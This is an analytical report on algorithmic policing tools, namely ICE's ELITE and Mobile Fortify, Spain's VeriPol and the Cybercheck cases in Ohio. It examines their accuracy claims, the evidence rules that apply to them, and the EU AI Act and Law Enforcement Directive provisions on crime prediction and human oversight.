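U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) works under different legal standards. Deportation is a civil process, so the government doesn't have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and immigration officials can sign arrest warrants without a judge. The Fourth Amendment still applies, but people outside the agency have fewer chances to check the evidence before an arrest.

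ICE uses ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), a program developed by the technology company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reports that the program shows potential deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. The addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

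In an Oregon court case, a deportation officer testified that ELITE shows how many people live in an area and "what's the likelihood of them actually being there". He said the raid under review was based on an "ELITE lead". According to Laperruque, the officer didn't know what data the program's recommendations came from. If so, he couldn't have told a recently confirmed address from an old one. Laperruque concludes that the AI rating drove ICE's actions. The testimony supports this for the choice of location, but it doesn't show what officers checked before detaining people there.

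If an address score of 80% is well calibrated, one in five visits to addresses with that score will be to a home where the target doesn't live. Even when the address is right, the score doesn't indicate the immigration status of other people there. ICE could test the scores by recording whether officers find that the target lives at each address. This would be easier than testing a risk score, because officers would learn the outcome at the visit instead of years later.

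ICE officers also scan faces with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. In 2025 Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told the committee's members or staff that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of a person's status. Thompson said an officer may ignore evidence of US citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is not a citizen. Laperruque treats this as ICE policy, but Thompson was relaying officials' statements, and a written policy could be narrower.

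A face match can at best show who someone is. Their immigration status comes from a record linked to the photo, and that record may be wrong or out of date. An officer on the street may also struggle to tell whether a birth certificate is genuine or belongs to the person holding it. That justifies checking the certificate against official records, but not ignoring it. If Thompson's account is accurate, a citizen the app misidentifies could show an officer valid proof of citizenship and still be detained.

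## Accuracy claims without independent tests: VeriPol and Cybercheck

Police who use software to judge whether a robbery victim is lying, or whether a suspect was near a murder, often don't find out when it is wrong, whereas immigration officers who act on a wrong address score may find out as soon as someone opens the door. From 2018 to 2024, Spain's National Police used a program called VeriPol to estimate, from the wording of a robbery report, how likely it was that the victim had made it up. In the United States, investigators have used reports from a program called Cybercheck that supposedly place a suspect near a crime scene. The public accuracy figures for both programs were above 90% and came from the people who built them.

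### How VeriPol scored a report

Miguel Camacho-Collados, one of VeriPol's developers, had been a police inspector in Granada who grew frustrated with fake robbery complaints, according to Scientific American's *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police*. He had moved to the Interior Ministry by the time he and three academics described the method in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, 2018).

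The program reduced each word to its dictionary form and dropped common words such as articles. It also dropped the names of provinces and regions, because police in some places are better at catching false reports and the model could otherwise have treated a place name as a sign of lying. The program then counted words, sentences and parts of speech. For each word, it recorded whether it appeared, how often, the logarithm of that count and a ratio. A statistical method called LASSO kept the most useful features by setting the weights of the others to zero.

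The last step was ridge logistic regression, which turns the features into a probability while keeping the weights small:

probability that the report is false = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is 0.1513 plus the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The word "lawyer" has a weight of 0.43 and "bus" has −0.52. If a report would otherwise score 50%, adding "lawyer" raises it to 61%, while adding "bus" lowers it to 37%. Reports scoring above 50% counted as false in the published tests. A report with none of the features would score 54%, although Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues write that reports start out as presumably true.

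VeriPol scored a report as more likely to be false if it mentioned insurance, an iPhone, or an attacker who came from behind or wore a helmet. Short reports and phrases like "could not see" also raised the score, while mentions of a doctor, a neighbour or the attacker's beard lowered it. The developers concluded that honest victims give more detail, which fits earlier research on fake online reviews. But someone robbed from behind by a man in a motorcycle helmet has little detail to give, and may mention insurance because they want to make a claim.

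A police officer writes the report after questioning the victim, so VeriPol analysed the officer's account rather than the victim's own words. An officer who already doubted the victim might have asked more about insurance or written down less. VeriPol could then have given a high score partly because of the officer's suspicion, and the officer might have taken the score as confirmation.

VeriPol's weights are at least public, unlike those of COMPAS. But people who plan to lie can read them too, and the developers acknowledge that someone could learn from the model how to get away with a false report.

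### Where the 91% came from

The developers used 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, of which 588 were labelled false and 534 true. One officer with long experience of interrogation and lie detection spent two years classifying reports and discarded many that were uncertain. The developers don't explain what evidence the officer relied on. The 91% therefore measures how often VeriPol agreed with one officer about the clearer cases, and leaves out many of the uncertain ones that police also handle.

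To test the model, the developers held back one report, built the model from the other 1,121, predicted the missing label, and repeated this for every report. The test is fair only if the held-back report has no influence on the model. The published settings appear to use a single fixed list of 160 features, which suggests that the developers chose the features once, using all the reports. If so, the 91% accuracy figure is too high, though nobody can tell by how much without rerunning the test.

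VeriPol correctly classified 1,027 of the 1,122 reports. It identified 545 of the 588 false reports and wrongly flagged 52 of the 534 true ones as false, a false positive rate of 9.7%.

The best evidence for VeriPol is that it did better than two police experts who judged 659 of the same reports. The experts were right 76% and 73% of the time, compared with 93% for VeriPol. They wrongly called 37% and 61% of the true reports false, while VeriPol's figure was 11%. If those officers were typical, an honest victim's report was more likely to be called false by an officer than by VeriPol. But the experts had only the text and couldn't question anyone, and the answers counted as correct came from another officer's judgement.

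About half of the reports in the test were false, and the share in an ordinary police station may be very different. In 2015 Spanish police proved about 4% of robbery reports false, but they left over 80% of robbery cases unsolved, so the real share could be much higher. The developers' rough estimate was 57%, the figure for the police department best at finding false reports. One department's figure is a weak basis for a national estimate, since the share identified as false ranged from 0% to 20% across urban areas.

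With VeriPol's published error rates, the value of a flag depends heavily on which figure is right.

| Share of reports that are really false | Reports flagged per 1,000 | Share of flagged reports that are really false |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 131 | 28% |
| 20% | 263 | 70% |
| 57% | 570 | 93% |

Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol* (2025) reports that police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol in 2019 and concluded, using the program and other means, that 2,338 were false. If those were the only false ones, the published error rates imply that VeriPol flagged about 6,800 complaints and that roughly two-thirds of those flags were wrong. Police surely missed some false complaints, so the true share of wrong flags was probably lower, but the ministry hasn't published the number of flags.

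### Why the confessions don't settle it

The developers also had results from a field pilot in June 2017, when police used VeriPol for a week in Murcia and a week in Málaga on new robbery reports and all robbery cases still open from earlier that year. Officers questioned people whose reports got a high score, and about 83% of those questioned confessed to lying. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues call this a lower bound on the share of flagged reports that were false, because some liars wouldn't have confessed.

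It is a lower bound only if every confession was true and police questioned everyone VeriPol had flagged. The confession rate leaves out any flagged people whom officers chose not to question. An officer who believes a computer has caught someone lying may also push harder for a confession, and some honest victims might give in to end the interview, especially if they had lost only a phone. Most of the confessions were probably true, since admitting to a false report means admitting to a crime. But the flag helped produce the evidence that was supposed to test it, much as Chicago's list could lead to the arrests that seemed to confirm it.

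The pilot also had no comparison group. Police didn't put people with low scores through the same questioning, so nobody knows how many of them would have confessed, or how many liars VeriPol missed. If 60% of people with low scores had also confessed, the 83% would be much weaker evidence of VeriPol's accuracy.

Cardiff University's *Scientists develop lie detector test for written text* compared the pilot with the average number of false reports detected in June from 2008 to 2016, which was 3.33 in Murcia and 12.14 in Málaga. Police closed dozens of cases in a week during the pilot, but they were working through months of open cases with help from visiting experts in false reports. Those experts might have closed many of the cases without VeriPol, so the comparison may make the tool look more effective than it was.

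Even the counts are uncertain, because the developers give 25 and 39 closed cases in one passage and 31 and 49 in another. Their percentages fit 31 confessions from 38 people in Murcia and 39 from 46 in Málaga.

A better pilot would have included people with high and low scores and had officers question them without knowing their scores. Investigators could then have checked their accounts against camera footage, phone records or insurance claims. This would have taken longer than a week, but the police went on to use VeriPol for six years.

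### Why police stopped using it

The Interior Ministry announced in 2018 that every police station would get VeriPol. Two years later, AlgorithmWatch's *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector* reported that it was still unclear whether the program worked as intended. Use had collapsed by 2022, when police analysed only 3,762 complaints with it. Officers at the Vigo station had stopped using it because they lacked training.

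Police stopped using VeriPol altogether on 21 October 2024. The ministry told Civio the reason was that the program wasn't valid in court proceedings. This is a strange reason, because VeriPol was meant to help officers decide which complaints to investigate. Police still follow up anonymous tips, which may also be useless in court.

Two other things may have contributed. Three months earlier, the European Union had published its AI Act, which classes polygraphs and similar tools as high-risk. In September, *Three predictive policing approaches in Spain* (2024), by University of Valencia researchers, criticised VeriPol's small sample, the 57% estimate and the lack of a protocol for officers. The ministry hasn't said that either influenced it.

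In 2023, Civio asked the ministry for VeriPol's technical details. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide them, but the ministry sent only links to press releases. When Civio later asked how many complaints VeriPol had flagged, the ministry refused to answer. The model's weights are available in an academic journal, but outsiders can't find out how often it wrongly flagged honest people's complaints.

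### What Cybercheck offered

With Cybercheck, even the method is secret. Adam Mosher developed Cybercheck and runs the company behind it, Global Intelligence Inc. A Cybercheck report described in *State v. Rankin* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2024) calls the program "an Open-Source Intelligence Framework", a term for tools that gather publicly available information. The program looks for online events, such as "an email ID hitting off a wireless access point", and connects them to a suspect, a person of interest or a victim. It then places that person's "cyber profile" at a location and time.

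A wireless router can keep a record of nearby devices, so the basic idea isn't absurd. But to check a particular claim, an expert would need to know which router was involved, where the record came from and what evidence links the email address to the defendant. The source of the record is especially important because people can't normally look up a private router's log online.

The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* describes the case of Adarus Black, who was convicted of murder in a drive-by shooting and sentenced to life in prison. The prosecution had no direct evidence that Black was at the scene. Mosher testified that Cybercheck had located Black's phone within a few feet of it "with more than 90% accuracy". Jurors later said they wouldn't have convicted Black without Mosher's testimony and the report.

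It isn't clear what the 90% referred to. It could mean that nine in ten locations are correct to within a few feet, or that the program links a device to the right person nine times in ten. Neither means there was a 90% chance that Black was there, though a juror might easily have understood it that way. If the program wrongly placed one in ten absent people at a crime scene, detectives who ran it on ten innocent people should expect it to place one of them there. VeriPol's 91% has plenty of problems, but researchers can find them because the developers published the sample size, the labelling method and the errors. The Ohio appeal rulings give no similar details for Cybercheck's figure.

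### The Ohio rulings

Three murder defendants in Summit County, Ohio, tried to find out how Cybercheck had reached its conclusions. Two were brothers, Demonte and Demetrius Carr. Prosecutors believed the Carrs had killed a man, identified in court records as J.A., the day after he killed their brother. The Cybercheck report placed J.A. near the first murder and the Carrs near the second.

According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' ruling in *State v. Carr* (2024), Demonte Carr's lawyers asked for the program's data, sources and software in June 2023. They argued that their experts couldn't evaluate Mosher's work without the software. Prosecutors said they had handed over everything they had and that the rest belonged to the company. Mosher testified that in another case he had offered to spend days showing a defendant's experts how the technology worked. But he wouldn't "blindly send" the information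 to anyone, even with a court order to keep it confidential.

The trial judge gave prosecutors 48 hours to produce the material and excluded the Cybercheck evidence when they didn't. On 11 September 2024 the appeals court reversed the exclusion. It said that a judge must use the mildest penalty that serves the purpose of the disclosure rules, and that this judge hadn't tried delaying the trial, subpoenaing Mosher or holding a hearing on the method's reliability. The defence hadn't asked for such a hearing.

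The third defendant, Javion Rankin, had been under indictment since April 2021. The trial judge ordered prosecutors to give Rankin's lawyers the software and algorithms. Prosecutors said they couldn't get the algorithms from the company. The judge then tried to replicate the Cybercheck results himself using Google, included images from his searches in his order, and excluded the evidence. A week after the Carr ruling, the appeals court reversed this decision too, because judges may not investigate the facts on their own.

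The judge was right to want an independent check, but his own check had the same defect as Cybercheck. Neither side could question his method before he relied on it.

Neither ruling found that Cybercheck works. The appeals court sent the cases back to the trial judges, who still had to decide whether juries could hear the evidence. It also left open whether prosecutors must disclose Cybercheck's software. Prosecutors must disclose material that is "reasonably available" to them, and the court said there was an argument that the software qualifies because it is sold only to law enforcement. If courts accept that argument, police can't avoid disclosure by buying their analysis from a private company. The Week reports that a judge in New York excluded Cybercheck evidence.

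### What it takes to check a secret method

A result is reproducible if another expert can get the same answer from the same data and method. Trying to reproduce a Cybercheck result would show whether it follows from the data, and the expert could then look for errors in the data and the method. A matching answer wouldn't prove that Cybercheck is right, because a faulty program can make the same mistake every time.

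Mosher's offer of a supervised demonstration might have helped if he had let the experts choose what to test. For example, they could have given him the names of 50 people and asked where each had been at a certain time, without telling him the true locations. This blind test would measure the program's accuracy without revealing its code, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse one.

A good result in a blind test would validate Cybercheck, but to verify its claim about Rankin, his experts would still need the underlying records, such as the router log and whatever connected it to him. In some cases, investigators could check the location independently by getting records from the phone company. If those records put the phone near the scene, prosecutors can present them instead of the Cybercheck report. If the records show nothing, the jury has only Cybercheck's output to rely on, and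 access to the program's data matters most.

### A lead or a proof

Police can reasonably start an investigation with less reliable information than a jury needs to convict. *Applications of Data Science in Policing* (Liberatore, Quijano-Sánchez and Camacho-Collados) presents VeriPol as a tool to support investigations. An officer who saw a high score for a robbery report could look for camera footage before questioning the victim again. If the footage showed the attack, the score would have done little harm.

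But police could also go straight to the interrogation, and a wrong score would then turn a robbery victim into a suspect. If the person confessed, a court might consider the confession without ever considering the score that led to it. So the ministry's concern about validity in court may be less strange than it looks, though the ministry hasn't explained it that way.

Detectives could also have used the Cybercheck report on Black as a lead, to decide which phone or camera records to request, and dropped it if they found nothing. Instead, by the jurors' account, it decided the verdict. A method that is wrong one time in ten leaves far too much doubt for a murder conviction when it is the only evidence of where someone was.

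### The rules for expert evidence

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 is supposed to stop unreliable methods from reaching a jury. The side offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

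In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested a scientific method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is and whether its field generally accepts it. Ohio has its own Rule 702, and lawyers there can also ask for a Daubert hearing.

A Daubert hearing might have been the Carrs' best option, because the prosecution would have had to show that Cybercheck was reliable. Their lawyers said they needed the software to prepare a challenge, understandably, since it is hard to criticise a method you can't see. But if Mosher had still refused to explain at the hearing how it worked, the judge could have excluded it for that reason, and an appeals court would have found that decision harder to overturn. In another Ohio murder case, a judge heard testimony before trial about whether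 phone-tracking software called Trax was reliable enough to use, according to WFMJ's *Judge deciding whether phone-tracking tech can be used*.

These hearings depend on lawyers asking for them and judges understanding the answers. *AI Takes the Stand*, an article for white-collar lawyers, reports that courts have had mixed results applying the rules to AI. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, now explains how AI works. Writing for the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, Jeng (2024) warns in *Wrongful Convictions Revealed the Dangers of Trusting Unvalidated Science* that police are adopting AI tools that nobody has independently tested, as they once did with discredited forensic methods.

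Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so it may not cover a computer's output that a party offers without an expert to explain it. A committee of the federal judiciary has proposed Rule 707 to address this. The version published for comment in August 2025 would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence presented without an expert, if the same evidence would have to meet Rule 702 coming from a witness. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

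The proposed Rule 707 would have made little difference to Cybercheck. It would apply only in federal courts, and the Ohio cases were in state courts. Mosher was also going to testify as an expert, so the ordinary rule already covered him. Rule 707 would matter more if a federal prosecutor had a detective read out a Cybercheck report. The prosecutor would then have to show that the report used sufficient data and a reliable method, which would be difficult without the source records and a proper test.

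Some lawyers object that existing rules let judges exclude such evidence. Others worry that Rule 707 would encourage parties to offer computer output without an expert, leaving the other side with nobody to cross-examine. It is also unclear what counts as a simple instrument. A thermometer does, but a breathalyser is harder to classify because it contains software.

The comment period for Rule 707, a proposed federal evidence rule, ended in February 2026, and the rule isn't in force. It needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress then has time to block it. It can't take effect before December 2027.

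## European Union rules on crime prediction and human oversight

Most of the European Union's duties for police and court software begin in December 2027, which is also the earliest that Rule 707 could take effect. These duties come from the AI Act, a 2024 law that bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others that it classes as high-risk. The Act's ban on some kinds of crime prediction already applies, as does the Law Enforcement Directive, a 2016 data protection law that limits automated decisions by police.

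### The ban on predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act bans selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based solely on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their reliability, behaviour or movements. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains the principle that authorities should judge people on their actual behaviour, not on what a program predicts.

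The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. The European Commission, the EU's executive, interpreted the ban in February 2025 in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. One example in the guidelines, according to the law firm Wiggin, is a police system that predicts crime from only a person's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. The Act probably bans that system, but the ban might not apply if the system also used other kinds of information. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines require the other information to be "real, substantial, and meaningful", so that developers can't escape the ban by adding a trivial fact. A ten-year-old parking ticket presumably wouldn't be enough, but a witness's account of the person buying a weapon might be.

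The rules also make an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The word "already" suggests that the human assessment must come first. Police who have footage of a man carrying stolen goods can use software to help assess his role, but the exception doesn't clearly apply if a program names him first and an officer then looks for reasons to suspect him.

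The ban also doesn't cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences, or systems used only for national security. A system that also serves ordinary policing must comply. The ban applies to some private companies that use these systems, such as a bank legally required to screen customers for money laundering.

The European Commission's examples suggest that the ban will rarely apply to people whom police have already arrested. *Law Enforcement*, a Commission guidance page, describes a program that estimates how likely detained young suspects are to reoffend. The Commission treats this as high-risk but lawful, because the detention means there are "verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". It applies the same reasoning to prisoners and people on probation. On that view, the ban would hardly affect tools like COMPAS or Durham's HART.

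This reading is generous to the police. An arrest for burglary gives officers facts about that burglary, but a prediction of the suspect's next crime may still depend entirely on their profile. The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could take a stricter view.

### Police and court uses on the high-risk list

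If the ban doesn't apply, the system may still be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. These entries matter most in criminal cases. The examples are the European Commission's, except for the face search.

| High-risk use | Example |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's risk of becoming a crime victim | A domestic violence risk score |
| Polygraphs and similar tools | Analysing a suspect's facial expressions during questioning |
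| Evaluating the reliability of evidence | Checking whether someone has altered a video |
| Assessing the risk of offending or reoffending, not solely from profiling | A score that informs a parole decision |
| Profiling people during an investigation | Picking out possible suspects from a register of sex offenders |
| Identifying people remotely from their biometric data | Searching a database for a face seen on camera |
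| Helping a judge research facts and law or apply the law to a case | Drafting part of a judgment |

The entry on reoffending mentions only law enforcement authorities, but the Commission reads it as covering scores used in criminal courts too. A European version of COMPAS would therefore be high-risk. Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, such as checking whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a form, can avoid the high-risk class. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption.

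The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classifies court software as high-risk if it helps with judging, for example by analysing the facts of a case and suggesting how precedents apply. Software for office work, such as transcribing hearings or assigning cases to judges by workload, is not high-risk. Recital 61 of the AI Act states the underlying principle that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law's purpose but doesn't create a separate duty, so a defendant would need to rely on one of the Act's articles.

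The Commission's list leaves out software that detects weapons, gunshots or unusual movements without identifying anyone, although some of these systems prompt the fastest police responses. It would probably exclude the gun detector whose alert led to armed police being sent to a student with a bag of Doritos. An ordinary number-plate reader would probably be excluded too, because it identifies a vehicle, not a person. But software that searched plate scans for drivers with suspicious travel histories would probably count as profiling, since the definition includes a person's movements.

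The Act applies only to "AI systems", and Recital 12 excludes systems that merely follow rules written by people. A points score that a committee invented may therefore fall outside the Act, even if a computer adds up the points. A score whose developers estimated the weights from past cases is harder to classify. Spain's VioGén does the job described in the first row of the table, but its maker could argue that it isn't AI because it uses no machine learning.

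A recent Dutch case shows why outside checks on simple tools matter. Probation staff used the OxRec algorithm about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. If that error rate held for a whole year, about 11,000 assessments a year were wrong. The justice ministry told the probation service to adjust OxRec or stop using it.

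### Article 14: what an overseer must be able to do

Article 14, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
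- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

If the Act covers VioGén, the power to reverse an output may matter there, because officers can raise the system's scores but not lower them.

People can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. A provider might try to meet this requirement with an on-screen warning, but an officer could read the warning, agree with it and still accept a wrong score at the end of a long shift. The warning could do as little to verify a score as the notice that Wisconsin courts attach to COMPAS.

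Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question how the law divides responsibility for automation bias. The Act addresses its awareness requirement to providers, but the bias also depends on conditions that providers don't control. For example, a software company can show the uncertainty next to a score, but it can't reduce an officer's caseload or stop a supervisor from criticising staff who disagree with the program.

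Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two people who only compared the same photos might satisfy this rule, but they would not satisfy Detroit's rule on face matches.

EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the two-person check if they consider it disproportionate. An exemption may be reasonable in an emergency, such as when officers searching for a kidnapped child have minutes to act, but the wording doesn't limit it to emergencies. A false match can do the most harm when it leads to an arrest.

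### What police forces and courts must do

The Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system a "deployer". Article 26, in the same European Commission edition, requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Support should arguably include enough time to read a case file, though Article 26 doesn't specify how much.

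Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. Public authorities may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU's database of such systems. Police systems are listed in a non-public part of that database, so registration helps regulators more than defendants.

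Police must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That could be too short for someone like Kimberlee Williams, who learned years after her arrest that a face search had led to it. However, police who search for a face in recorded footage must also document each use in the police file, where a defence lawyer is more likely to find it.

Article 26 requires police to get approval for these searches, either in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to review by a court. They don't need approval for the first identification of a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Police may therefore not need approval for a search like the ones that led to Williams and Angela Lipps.

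Police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of such a search, which is the more useful protection for a wrongly matched person. A warrant application based only on a face match should fail this test. It is less clear whether the application would still fail if a detective added that the two photos look alike.

### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, in the European Commission's edition, a person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The explanations must cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

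Article 86 would have given Eric Loomis a direct account of how much COMPAS had influenced his sentence, which he lacked. It might not have given him the weights COMPAS used, because it applies to the decision. A court might therefore comply by explaining that a high score was one of four reasons for the sentence, even if it could not explain the score itself.

National or EU law can restrict the right to an explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Police could argue that an explanation would reveal their methods. That may justify withholding some details, but telling suspects that a score counted against them usually doesn't show them how to manipulate it.

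### Which rules apply now

The EU postponed much of this in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its main stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on crime prediction based solely on a profile |
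| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general provisions, including Article 86 on paper |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The 2027 date is the main one for police and courts. The 2028 date applies to AI that is a safety component of a product covered by its own EU safety laws, or that is itself such a product.

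The EU didn't postpone Article 86 of the Act, but the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A suspect who asked for an explanation today might succeed, but the text also supports a police force that replies that no system is legally high-risk yet.

The 2030 deadline could matter more than the others. If a system is in use before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the high-risk duties don't apply to it at first. According to the European Union, this depends on the date of the first unit, so a company can keep selling the same model. A police force wanting to avoid the new duties until 2030 would have a reason to buy a system early and leave it unchanged, even if an update would make it more accurate.

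Deployers must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the Omnibus they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, violating the crime prediction ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These figures are aimed at companies, and each country decides how far it can fine its own public authorities.

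### Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive already limits automated decisions by police. It requires each EU country to ban decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A country can make exceptions by law, but it must provide safeguards, at least the right to have a human intervene.

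Article 11 also restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on race, health or political opinions, and bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on that data.

"Solely" refers to the basis for the prediction in the AI Act's ban, but to the basis for the decision in Article 11. A program could fall outside the ban because it used solid evidence of past crimes, yet its use could still fall under Article 11 if an officer did whatever it recommended. Article 11 also covers automated processing that isn't AI, so a police force can't avoid it by using a simple points score.

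Its reach is limited in other ways. Adding someone to a list that leads officers to watch them may not count as a decision that significantly affects them, especially if they never find out. A right to human intervention may also come too late for a suspect who has already been held overnight.

### Passenger data and individual review

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, described what a proper check involves in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). A Belgian human rights group of the same name had challenged Belgium's law on passenger name records, the booking data that airlines give to national authorities. Software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out people involved in terrorism or serious crime.

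The Court upheld the EU directive behind the law but interpreted it strictly. A person must individually review each hit by non-automated means before the data-processing unit passes it to police. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Court held that this review must rely on objective criteria and ensure that the automated processing is non-discriminatory. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the program's result, the authorities should give preference to the reviewer's conclusion where appropriate.

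The Court had good reason to insist on human review. It noted that in 2018 and 2019, reviewers found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were false positives. The reviewers were evidently doing more than approving the software's output, and without them police would have received the false positives too.

The ruling also rejected machine learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention. The Court reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may have no effective way to challenge the result. When a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and how the program applied them, and so must the passenger, except where state security is at stake. Loomis had no comparable right in Wisconsin to examine how his risk score was calculated.

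*Ligue des droits humains* doesn't automatically apply to other police software, because it concerns the passenger data directive's own requirement for individual review. The judgment is still the best guide to what the Court expects from a human check.

### When a score counts as a decision

The Court went further in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German company, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a person credit, that person asked SCHUFA about the score. The company explained in general terms how its scores worked but wouldn't disclose how much weight it gave each factor, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision to refuse credit.

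The case concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If producing the score did not count as a decision, neither company would have to give a proper explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

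The Court also found that this kind of scoring is profiling. As the European Commission describes the reasoning, the company places a person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes the person will behave as the group did. A police risk score works in much the same way, so this part of *SCHUFA* helps explain what the AI Act's ban covers.

It is less clear whether the "draws strongly" test binds police. The GDPR generally doesn't apply when police process data to prevent or investigate crime, because the Law Enforcement Directive covers that work. The gap that worried the Court also may not exist when a police force both calculates a score and acts on it, because the organisation making the decision then knows the method.

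But Article 11 of the Directive uses the same central phrase as Article 22, "based solely on automated processing, including profiling". The gap appears when one body passes a score to another, as when police send a risk score to a judge who can't recalculate it, or a private company sells scores to police. The argument for applying *SCHUFA* is strongest in those cases and weaker when a police force both produces and uses its scores.

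### A 70% score and a signature

Suppose police in an EU country arrest a man over a burglary. A machine learning program uses his age, address and earlier arrests to estimate that he has a 70% risk of reoffending, and recommends that he report to a police station every day until his case ends. An officer signs the order without opening the man's file, which contains a note that two of the earlier arrests were of his brother, who had given the police the man's name.

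Even if the program is well calibrated, three in ten people with that score won't reoffend. This man's score is also wrong for a reason the officer could have found in a minute.

The AI Act's ban probably doesn't apply to his case, because the Commission treats the arrest as a verifiable fact linked to a crime. If police had never arrested him and the program had selected him only by his age and address, the ban would probably apply.

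From December 2027, Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act would give some protection to a person scored by a new system. The police force would need to show that the officer using the system had the training, authority and support to reject the score. A force that could show this might have complied even if nobody checked that particular score. These duties fall on the developer and the force, not on the officer personally.

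Article 11 of the Directive is his best argument, and he can use it now. An order to report every day significantly affects him, and because the officer's signature contributed nothing to the decision, it was in practice based solely on automated processing. It would be unlawful unless national law allowed such decisions and provided safeguards.

A human signature on a police order may not be enough to satisfy the rules. In their 2018 guidance on the GDPR, European data protection authorities wrote that an organisation can't avoid the rules by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance isn't about police, but it is persuasive because the rules for police share wording with the GDPR.

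If the officer had skimmed the file, missed the note and signed mainly because of the score, the decision would be less clearly automated. *SCHUFA* could then affect the outcome, because its test depends on how strongly the officer relied on the score. If a court applied that test to police, the score itself could count as the decision.

### Does "solely" invite token review?

Critics of the word "solely" say it creates an incentive for superficial review. The easiest way to stop a decision from being solely automated is to have someone approve it, and a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case can approve 180 an hour. This could leave people worse off than an openly automated system would. A country that authorises automated decisions by police must give people a right to human intervention, but police may deny that the right applies if they can say that a human was involved from the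 start.

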